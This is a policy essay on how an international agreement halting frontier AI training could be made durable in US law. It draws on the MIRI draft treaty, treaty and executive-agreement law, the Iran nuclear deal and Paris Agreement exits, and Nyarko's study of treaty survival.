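# Making an international halt on frontier AI hard to reverse in domestic law

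## What a halt agreement would ask of domestic law

A halt on frontier AI is a legal ban on training or developing AI systems above a set level of computing power or capability. Frontier systems are the most capable of their time. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so advocates usually propose a halt agreement, in which many states promise each other that they will impose the same ban. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists. If states concluded one, each would have to turn the promise into rules that bind its own companies, laboratories and officials, and those rules would have to stay in force after the government that made them left office.

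How long the domestic laws would have to last depends on what the halt is for. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still be too short. Some advocates hope a halt would last long enough for a generation of cognitively enhanced researchers to grow up and work on the problem.

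The US holds five presidential elections and ten House elections over twenty years. Under the constitutional term limit, at least three people would serve as president in that time. It would be surprising if no president or Congress wanted to end the halt. A later government that wants to end the halt is a hostile successor, and the question is how much the law could do to stop it.

### The MIRI draft

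In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, published a draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work there. They offer it as an illustration and accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join. The draft is detailed enough to show what a government would have to do at home.

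The main limits apply to training, the process in which a computer adjusts an AI system's internal numbers until the system performs well. The agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations instead. Developers need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run in advance and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Article IV obliges each state to ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

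Companies had already trained models with far more compute than that threshold when the draft came out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

A second limit, on hardware, would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might have a cluster of roughly that size. With a faster, less precise number format and the chips busy half the time, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored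 cluster could therefore cross into the monitored training range, but would find the banned range impractical.

All this requires a good deal of domestic law. Under Article V, each state has 120 days to find every cluster above the limit on its territory, including those in private hands, and bring it under monitoring. Under Article IX, each state must create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers near forbidden topics, penalises those who pursue them, and handles accidental discoveries. States must also pass any statutes needed for the penalties. But the agency's remit covers only restricted research, meaning work that would make powerful AI cheaper to train or the halt harder to verify. The draft names no domestic enforcer for the compute limits, so each state would have to choose one.

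The agreement is deliberately hard to change. Under Article XIV, amendments require the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. A technical body can adjust definitions and thresholds faster, but council members can veto its changes too. A new US government therefore could not loosen the terms without China's consent. The two governments together could rewrite the terms for everyone, and the article does not require any legislature to approve the change.

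Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date, but a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues took this test from existing arms control treaties. During the 12 months, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or disable them, under outside supervision. If it later works towards superintelligence, the remaining parties may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force.

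This penalty is very heavy on paper, but it would work only if officials of the very government that wants the chips let the dismantling go ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

None of the fifteen articles specifies which legal form a state should use at home, or who inside the state may give notice. International agreements usually leave such matters to each country, but the omission may also reflect the drafters' limited expertise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its authors as "not well-versed in international law".

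### Two layers of law

A halt agreement would create obligations under international law between the United States, China and the other parties, but a US court or agency can make a company in California comply only as far as domestic law allows. A later government that opposes the halt can undo either the international commitment or the domestic law and leave the other in force.

International and domestic law can differ on who may end a commitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) explains the international rule, which comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Most governments treat the convention as the standard statement of treaty law. Under it, a head of state's notice of withdrawal is effective if it meets the agreement's own terms, even if the country's constitution required a vote first. A president might thus end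 US membership in a halt agreement, as far as every other party was concerned, while Americans were still arguing about whether the president had the power to do so.

The other gap is that Congress may override an existing treaty in domestic law by statute, as the American Society of International Law explains in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. The United States would still be bound to its treaty partners and would be in breach, so US courts try hard to read the statute and the treaty as compatible. But if Congress has made its intention plain, the company in California may go ahead and train.

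### The legal forms, from weakest to strongest

US law offers an unusually wide choice of forms. The table follows the classification in Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), prepared for Congress, and adds the constitutional provision at the end.

| Form | Who must agree to create it | Ordinary example | Binding towards other states? | Enforceable at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
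| Political commitment | The president | Helsinki Accords of 1975, on security and human rights in Europe | No | No |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on presidential authority alone | Vietnam peace agreement of 1973 | Yes | In a few areas, such as settling claims against foreign governments |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress | North American Free Trade Agreement | Yes | Yes, with the rank of a statute, if self-executing or backed by a statute |
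| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes, with the rank of a statute, if self-executing or backed by a statute |
| Legislation | Majorities in both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses over a veto | Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 | Not by itself | Yes |
| Constitutional provision | Two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states, by the usual route | The two-term limit on presidents | Not by itself | Yes, above every statute and treaty |

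A political commitment can still matter a great deal, and the Obama administration chose this form for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of the international agreements the United States concludes. The table leaves out one type of executive agreement, which a president makes under authority from an earlier treaty. The detailed arrangements for US military bases abroad often take this form, and the technical annexes of a halt agreement might too.

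Legislation in this setting is mostly implementing legislation, a domestic statute that turns an international obligation into rules for people and companies. The two chemical weapons entries are an example. The convention binds the United States to other governments, and the 1998 act allowed federal prosecutors to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court later held that the act did not reach so local a crime. A halt would probably also need both an international agreement and a domestic statute, since no single form in the table both binds the country to other governments and reliably binds companies at home.

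The ranking is only a rough guide to durability. It reflects how hard each form is to create and how far it reaches into domestic law, but not how many people must agree to end it, which can vary widely. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to undo than an ordinary decision of the same kind. Of the forms in the table, only the constitutional provision clearly does this.

### What a court would enforce

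A treaty provision is self-executing if courts apply it as domestic law without a further statute. Many provisions are not. In the leading case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in Texas courts, even though the United States was obliged under international law to comply with it, because the relevant treaties were not self-executing and Congress had passed no statute to implement them.

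In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled against the United States in a case brought by Mexico. US authorities had not told 51 Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate after arrest, which was guaranteed by a treaty the Senate had approved. The court held that the 51 were entitled to a fresh review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling. José Medellín, one of the 51, had been sentenced to death for murder in Texas and asked for his review. The Texas courts refused because he had raised the point too late under state rules.

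The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It accepted that the United States had an international obligation to comply. But the UN Charter says that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later, rather than an instruction to judges. The president's memorandum did not bind Texas either, because turning a non-self-executing obligation into domestic law is a task for Congress, not the president. Three justices dissented.

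This reasoning suggests that Senate approval alone would not be enough for a halt. In the MIRI draft each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" large training runs, which looks much more like a promise to legislate than a rule for judges to apply. Negotiators could choose other words, and the Senate could record that it meant the ban to apply directly. But Mulligan reports that lower courts have treated treaty provisions that spend money as non-self-executing, and have suggested the same for provisions that create criminal liability, because those powers belong to Congress. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. A bare prohibition might take effect without legislation, but prison terms and an inspectorate's budget probably would not. In practice, a US halt with real penalties needs a statute, whatever form the international agreement takes.

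Congress can later override a treaty provision in domestic law whether or not the provision is self-executing. A self-executing provision ranks equally with federal statutes, and when the two conflict, courts apply the newer one under the last-in-time rule. If the Senate approved a self-executing ban and Congress ten years later passed a law permitting the banned training runs, US courts would follow the law. A provision that is not self-executing takes domestic effect only through an implementing statute, which Congress can repeal. The Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that such legislation is "as much subject to modification and repeal" as any other.

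One legislature cannot bind the next. If the Congress that enacted a halt added a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later Congress could still repeal both the clause and the halt by an ordinary majority, because the clause would itself be part of an ordinary statute. A rule that ordinary majorities cannot repeal has to be set in higher law, which in the United States means the Constitution.

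### Three ways to end a halt

A later government that opposes the halt could escape it by formally withdrawing from the agreement, repealing the domestic law, or not enforcing that law. Legal forms can be compared by how many people must cooperate in each route, how long it takes, and what remains in force afterwards. The most important of these is the number of veto players, the political science term for people or bodies, such as a house of Congress, whose consent is needed.

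Formal withdrawal ends the international obligation. Under the MIRI draft, it takes 12 months and requires notice to the technical body. Who may send that notice for the United States depends on the form of the agreement, and for Article II treaties the question has long been disputed. Withdrawal does not necessarily end the domestic ban. The Congressional Research Service reports that some scholars think a president can unilaterally withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement but needs Congress to repeal its implementing statute. On that view, a US company would still face penalties for a large training run after the country had withdrawn. The statute's drafters could remove this protection, for instance by making the ban last only as long as the agreement.

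Congress could repeal the domestic ban with a majority in each house and the president's signature, or with two thirds of each house if the president vetoes the repeal. It could also repeal only part of the ban, for example by raising the permitted level of training tenfold or exempting the armed forces. The United States would still be a party to the agreement and would be violating it, so other states could respond as the agreement allows. But the newly permitted training would be lawful inside the country from the day the new act took effect.

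A president could stop enforcing the halt without changing any legal text. The president could appoint an agency head who opens no investigations, leaves inspectors' posts empty and interprets "training run" narrowly. Prosecutors could give priority to other cases. The US could also obstruct the halt internationally. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft acts by consensus, so the US member could block its budget and every short-notice inspection. None of these steps requires a vote in Congress or a notice period.

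It would not have to last long, either. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s, a number that only the very largest data centres of 2025 exceeded, would pass the banned threshold in under three hours and reach a hundred times that threshold in about twelve days. Technical restrictions on the chips could slow this down, if the government had left them in place. Chinese inspectors at the site would probably notice, and China could then protest or retaliate. Whether anyone inside the United States could force the agency to act would depend largely on whether Congress had given someone the right to sue.

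## Executive commitments and the Iran nuclear deal

A president could commit the United States to a halt without Congress, through a political commitment or a sole executive agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, observers generally accept that a president can also withdraw from either kind of commitment without Congress. Withdrawing from a political commitment does not violate international law, whatever its text says about withdrawal.

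Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers is the usual warning that one president can abandon another's commitment. Barack Obama made the deal without the Senate's consent, and Donald Trump left it less than three years later without asking Congress. Presidents of both parties still make commitments without the Senate's consent, for reasons that would also apply to a halt on frontier AI.

### The case for acting without Congress

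An Article II treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, so 34 opponents can block it. In recent decades each party has always had more senators than that. When a congressman asked in July 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become impossible. If China were willing to agree to a halt and 55 senators supported it, a treaty would still fail. A bill probably would too, because opponents can usually block one unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The president's only realistic option would then be an executive commitment.

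Executive commitments can also be made very quickly. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the two men had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. If an AI accident made a halt politically possible for only a few weeks, that difference in speed could decide whether a halt happened. But the 1991 pledges came with no inspections, and US officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its pledges.

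Governments can make some bargains only in private. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret. The missiles were gone by the following April. Parties to a halt might also want to keep some details secret, such as the locations of their military chip clusters or their methods for detecting cheating. But the ban itself would have to be public, because companies cannot obey a rule they have not seen. A leader's successor can also drop a secret promise easily, because voters and legislators cannot defend a promise they do not know about.

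Presidents use these forms often. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022), the first empirical study of the US practice, concludes that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and binding executive agreements. It also concludes that many of the most consequential recent US agreements were wholly or largely nonbinding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built two databases that together contain more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements. They focused on joint statements and communiqués, and on formal agreements between US departments or agencies and their foreign counterparts.

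Their work also explains why so many nonbinding agreements go unnoticed. The reporting rules for binding agreements traditionally did not cover them, so the executive branch neither collected them centrally nor reported them systematically to Congress. The true number is therefore probably higher than the databases show, although recent legislation has closed part of the reporting gap. However, the number of agreements does not show how long they last, which matters more for a halt than how easily a president can make an agreement.

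### How Obama made the Iran deal

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, including capping uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, for 15 years, and to let international inspectors check its compliance. In return, the other governments and the United Nations would lift sanctions.

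In a November 2015 letter to Representative Mike Pompeo, the State Department said the JCPOA was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and that nobody had signed it. Politicians and journalists nonetheless often call it one or the other. The text describes the parties' steps as "voluntary measures" and has no provisions for ratification or entry into force. Many commentators accept the administration's view that it was a political commitment, though the Congressional Research Service notes some debate. If the JCPOA had been a binding executive agreement, a president could still have left without Congress, but doing so while Iran complied might have put the United States in breach of international law.

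Kerry's answer about the Senate explains much of the choice of an executive commitment. That form also suited the American side of the deal, because Obama could ease sanctions without new powers. Congress had written waivers into the sanctions statutes, and he could revoke earlier presidents' orders. The risk was clear at the time. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

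Congress gave itself the power to review the deal through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) of May 2015, which passed the Senate 98 to 1. It covers any agreement with Iran about its nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, whether legally binding or not. The president had to send Congress the text within five days and could not ease statutory sanctions during the review period, which was 60 days that summer. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval that took away the president's power to waive those sanctions. But Obama could veto the resolution, and an override would need two thirds of both houses.

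INARA thus shifted the burden from supporters of an agreement to its opponents. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, whereas blocking the JCPOA required two thirds of both houses to override a veto. The resolution of disapproval never reached the president. On 10 September 2015, a Senate motion to end debate on it received 58 votes to 42, two short of the 60 required. The next day, the House voted 269 to 162 against a measure approving the deal.

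The Iran nuclear deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, none of them Republican. A treaty would have needed 67. A president can make an executive commitment despite opposition of that size, but the opposition will still be there at the next election, which in this case Trump won after campaigning against the deal.

The administration had meanwhile taken the deal to the UN Security Council, which unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, when the congressional review had barely begun. The resolution ended the earlier UN sanctions once Iran completed the first nuclear steps required by the deal, and it "calls upon" all member states to support the JCPOA. According to the Congressional Research Service, some lawyers read "calls upon" as an appeal without legal force, others as an obligation, and others as deliberately ambiguous. If the words created an obligation, the Security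 Council had turned at least part of a political commitment into binding international law. US courts would probably not have enforced it anyway, since Security Council resolutions usually need a statute to take effect in US law.

Resolution 2231 also included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the old UN sanctions. Any party to the deal that saw "significant non-performance" could notify the Security Council. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a single government could bring the sanctions back.

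### How Trump left it

INARA also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was proportionate and vital to US security. In October 2017 Trump declined to certify that the relief was proportionate. His refusal left the US in the deal but allowed Congress to restore the sanctions under expedited procedures. Congress did not restore them, although Republicans held majorities in both houses.

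On 8 May 2018 Trump, acting alone, announced the US exit from the deal and ordered the State Department and the Treasury by memorandum to restore the lifted sanctions within 180 days. Most of these were secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran. Each form of sanctions relief had its own legal basis, and officials reversed the forms one by one.

| What stood in the way of trade with Iran | How the Obama administration eased it | How the Trump administration restored it |
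|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that Congress had set by statute | Waivers, each valid for between 120 days and a year | The State Department withdrew waivers, leaving temporary ones for companies that were winding down |
| Sanctions that presidents had set by executive order | An order of January 2016 that revoked all or part of five earlier orders | A new executive order in August 2018 |
| Treasury blacklists of Iranian banks, companies and people | The Treasury removed more than 400 names | The Treasury listed hundreds of names in November 2018, many of them for the second time |
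| Bans on some trade by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries | Treasury licences | The Treasury revoked the licences in June 2018 |

None of these steps required a vote in Congress, notice to Iran or a finding that Iran had violated the deal. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, and the administration did not use the JCPOA's dispute procedure for suspected violations. The Congressional Research Service had concluded, in a report dated four days before the announcement, that nothing in domestic law would prevent a president from restoring the sanctions this way.

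Trump could have ended part of the sanctions relief by doing nothing, because keeping it in place required the president to renew waivers several times a year. His administration had last renewed waivers on 12 January 2018, and those with a 120-day limit would have expired on 12 May.

A halt imposed by executive order would have a better default, because such an order usually stays in force until a president revokes it. An order that rests on emergency economic powers is an exception, because a declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. But revoking a halt would take effect faster than leaving the JCPOA did. US officials took six months to restore the sanctions, partly to give companies time to wind down their business. A developer with an idle data centre could start a large training run on the day a president lifted the ban.

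### What survived the exit

The other parties stayed in the JCPOA, but most large European companies left Iran rather than lose access to the US market. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In talks with the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022 on restoring the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. US officials replied that they had no legal means to give one, and the talks failed, partly for this reason.

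China might well ask the same question about a halt. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to open its data centres to monitoring and give up large training runs. If it expected the next US president to withdraw from the agreement, it would have reason to hold something back, such as a hidden stock of chips. So a weak legal form can harm an agreement long before anyone withdraws.

Resolution 2231 outlasted US participation. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members held that the United States had lost the right to do so when it left the deal. The UN sanctions stayed lifted for another five years. On 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback by notifying the council of significant non-performance by Iran. A resolution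 to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected their return as legally invalid.

The UN sanctions relief, which one president could not cancel, stayed in place for more than seven years after the US exit. This is some evidence for putting a halt into a Security Council resolution as well. To repeal the resolution, a new US government would need nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members. But it could veto any council measure to enforce the halt against the United States, and an American company would still be free to train frontier models unless domestic law forbade it. Similarly, the UN relief for Iran remained formally in force while US sanctions prevented most of the trade it was supposed to allow.

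Whether a ratified treaty would have survived is another matter, since presidents have left treaties without Congress too.

### Out of the Paris Agreement, in, and out again

The Paris Agreement on climate change is a firmer kind of executive commitment because it is binding in international law. The Obama administration joined it in September 2016 as an executive agreement, without a vote in Congress, and never explained exactly which powers it relied on. The Congressional Research Service says it may have relied on an earlier climate treaty that the Senate had approved, existing statutes, or the president's own constitutional powers.

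Near the end of the Paris climate negotiations in December 2015, US diplomats found that the final text said developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies. They insisted on "should", because a new legal obligation to make those cuts might have required Senate approval. The agreement requires countries to submit an emissions target but not to meet it. This compromise would be harder to use in an agreement to halt frontier AI, because saying that countries "should" refrain from large training runs would make its main obligation non-binding.

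Unlike the JCPOA, the Paris Agreement has a withdrawal clause, which slowed the first US exit. No party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give notice until 4 November 2019 and did not leave until 4 November 2020, three years and five months after the announcement. The clause did not keep US climate policy in place during that time. On the day of the announcement, Trump said the United States would stop implementing the agreement immediately.

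Joe Biden accepted the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal had already expired, so this exit took only the one-year notice period, and the United States left again in January 2026.

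This record offers some support for executive commitments, because a president can rejoin one as easily as a predecessor left it, whereas rejoining a treaty might again require the votes of two thirds of the Senate. But even a short absence from a halt could do permanent damage. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s running for 107 days would perform about 9 × 10^26 operations, roughly 900 times the threshold for banned training. A government that rejoined could stop further runs, but it could not undo what the developers had learned or recall a model that someone had already copied.

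The three-year bar may still be worth imitating. It prevented Trump, who was elected in the agreement's first week, from completing a withdrawal before the next election. The MIRI draft allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice from the start, so a new president could complete a withdrawal with three years of the term left.

### The Islamabad Memorandum

In June 2026, the Trump administration made its own executive commitment to Iran. The two countries were at war, and Pakistan was mediating. According to Pakistan Today's *US and Iran Electronically Sign Islamabad MoU* (2026), the US and Iran agreed to stop military operations, reopen shipping routes through the Strait of Hormuz and begin 60 days of talks. The 14-point published text also covered sanctions relief and nuclear oversight, as Pakistan Today's *US releases Islamabad MoU text with Iran* (2026) describes.

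Those last two subjects made INARA relevant again. Congress had passed it to check Obama, but it has no expiry date and applies to later presidents and to nonbinding agreements. Its standard review period is 30 days, half the time the memorandum allowed for reaching a final deal, and the president may not ease statutory sanctions during the review. Bridgeman (2026) argued in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* that Congress should repeal the act because the alternatives were to prolong the war or ignore the law.

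INARA is an awkward model for a lasting halt because it slows a president who is making an agreement with Iran but not one who is leaving it. Trump's exit in 2018 did not trigger any review. Congress could write a review law for a halt that delayed loosening the ban instead, but a statute would need the votes that an executive commitment is meant to avoid.

The memorandum ran into trouble long before any change of government. Fighting had resumed by 4 July, a little over two weeks after the signing, according to Hussain H. Zaidi's Geo News column *The Islamabad MoU* (2026). Pakistan was still trying to rescue the memorandum in late August and reported significant progress after talks in Tehran. But the 60 days had passed without a final deal, according to PressTV's *Islamabad MoU* (2026), an Iranian state media report that blamed the United States. On 19 September, Dunya News' *Iran says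 efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* quoted an Iranian Interior Ministry spokesman as saying that efforts to revive it were under way and that Tehran expected the other side to honour its commitments. It is unclear whether those efforts have produced any results since.

The governments that signed the memorandum failed to carry it out themselves, without a hostile successor being involved, and it is hard to see how a stronger form in US law would have stopped the fighting. The memorandum did show how quickly two enemies can reach an executive commitment. It was also meant as an interim step toward a fuller agreement, which may be the most promising use of executive commitments for a halt. A US president and a Chinese leader could freeze large training runs immediately while their governments worked on something more durable. The danger is that the interim commitment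 becomes the whole agreement, or expires before a fuller one is reached.

### AI commitments that already exist

Presidents have already issued and revoked AI rules this way. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The rule only required reporting, but a president could revoke an executive ban in the same way.

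Trump's main commitment on AI safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.) He signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, put a dedicated team in charge of the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Several were already doing some of this, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

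The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

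A successor who opposed the accord could drop it without revoking anything. The president could stop convening the task force that meets with the companies, or tell them that the government no longer cares whether they comply. The companies can also withdraw. Consumer protection law might let regulators act against a company that misled customers about its safety practices, but a president who disliked the accord would be unlikely to encourage such cases. When Trump left the JCPOA, Iran could respond by enriching more uranium, and European governments could protest that he had broken a promise to them. No foreign government would have a comparable claim if a president dropped this accord, because it is between the US president and the companies, and other countries gave nothing in exchange for it.

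The accord does not limit training, so ending it would not let companies train anything they cannot train now. It could help a halt indirectly, because if the auditors and internal teams do their work, a later government would have people inside the companies who know how to check what a model can do. The text also mentions future "laws or regulations", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

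The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, is worded as a political commitment. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared warnings about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting systems down. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The Dutch government's website classifies the text as a "diplomatic statement", and it opens with the signatories reaffirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" (Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*).

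The United States and China did not sign, so a new US president would have nothing to withdraw from. A later government in a country that did sign could announce that it no longer supports the call, or ignore it, without giving notice or asking its parliament. France is due to elect a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot stand again.

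## The case for a Senate-ratified treaty

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal often say it would have lasted as a treaty. An Article II treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. Supporters of treaties think this requirement screens out commitments that one party is waiting to undo. Ratification also shows other governments that the president was willing to devote time and make concessions to get the commitment approved. A later president who wants to withdraw may face opposition from senators in their own party who voted for it.

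The claim about Iran is ambiguous, though, because it doesn't specify the treaty's terms. A treaty with the same terms as the deal would have failed in the Senate, because it would have needed the votes of at least 21 Republicans and no Republican senator supported the deal. A treaty with different terms that could win those votes might have lasted longer, but Iran might have refused it.

### The framers' reasoning

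The classic defence of the treaty clause is John Jay's *The Federalist 64*, published in March 1788 while the states debated whether to adopt the Constitution. Some critics wanted legislators to be able to repeal treaties like ordinary laws. Jay answered that a treaty is "only another name for a bargain", and that no country would make one with the United States if Americans could drop it whenever they liked. Since both sides had to consent to a treaty, he argued, both would have to consent to change or cancel it. He expected the Senate to provide steadiness because its members serve long terms and staggered elections always leave some experienced senators in office.

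Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist, no. 75* that neither the president nor the House should control treaties. A president who serves for four years and then returns to private life might betray the country's interests for money or foreign support. The House was too large, and its members changed too often, to keep a steady view of foreign affairs. Hamilton also defended counting only the senators present. If the Constitution required two thirds of all senators, every absence would count as a vote against, and some treaties would in practice need unanimity. He was wary of a stricter rule because any requirement above a majority lets a minority overrule the majority.

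Luke Schumacher, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, restated the case in *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, June 2026), which attacks the Islamabad Memorandum. He quotes Gouverneur Morris, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, who warned that nobody would trust a country that kept changing its policies. Another delegate, James Wilson, predicted that American treaties would be more permanent than a king's, which depended on "the temper of the man". Schumacher thinks executive agreements have brought back the weakness Wilson saw in monarchies. He considers the Iran memorandum a surrender, so he is glad it will be easy to abandon.

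Schumacher's main modern example of a durable treaty is the one that created NATO, which Trump has threatened to leave but has not tried to. But NATO has other protections, including strong support in Congress and a 2023 statute that restricts withdrawal. Schumacher also notes that many of the international arrangements Trump left in January 2026 rested on executive agreements alone. But Trump's order to leave them also covered the UN's 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

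The framers' argument has weakened in other ways since 1788. Jay relied on state legislatures to choose wise senators, but voters have elected senators directly since 1913. He also thought ordinary legislation could not override a treaty, but the Supreme Court later held that it can in domestic law. Senators still serve long, staggered terms, but these help preserve a treaty only if senators have some say in ending it. The Constitution does not specify how treaties end, and presidents have claimed the power to end them on their own.

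### Nyarko's study

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (American Journal of International Law, 2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements. Earlier studies had mostly examined why presidents chose one form over the other. His data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. Only 5 percent, or about 400, were Article II treaties. The rest were executive agreements, mostly congressional-executive agreements. Congress can approve these after seeing the text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, but far more often it passes a statute in advance that lets the president make agreements on some subject.

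Nyarko used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list, to find out when agreements ended. A companion guide shows which entries have disappeared since the previous year, and he counted those agreements as having broken down. About 20 percent had disappeared by the end of the period, after 7.3 years on average.

That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last, because it leaves out the 80 percent that were still in force. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes them. For each age, it measures the share of agreements surviving to that age that end in the following year. An agreement that began in 2005 and was still in force in 2012 counts as a survivor for seven years and then drops out of the calculation, without any guess about its future. The risk of ending at a given age is called the hazard. In the main model, Nyarko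 assumes that being a treaty multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age, and estimates that factor from the data.

Treaties might last longer for reasons unrelated to their form, so Nyarko controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 categories), the partner country, divided government and the president's strength in the Senate. One version of the model measured that strength by the share of seats held by the president's party. His preferred version used a score that also reflects how consistently each party's senators vote together. In every version, treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements.

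Nyarko illustrates the difference with a typical agreement from the data, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan. The hazard summed over the whole period is about 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. He describes these totals as the probabilities that the agreement broke down between 1982 and 2012. That overstates the risk, because the sum treats agreements that had already ended as if they could end again. The share still in force in 2012 is e^(−0.15), or about 86 percent, for treaties and e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, for executive agreements. On average, a treaty had about a 0.5 percent chance of ending in any year, compared with 1.7 percent for an executive agreement.

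The State Department's list does not separate congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements, which earlier counts had put at 5 to 6 percent of the total. Nyarko therefore dropped up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, and treated them all as sole executive agreements. Treaties still lasted longer than the remaining agreements.

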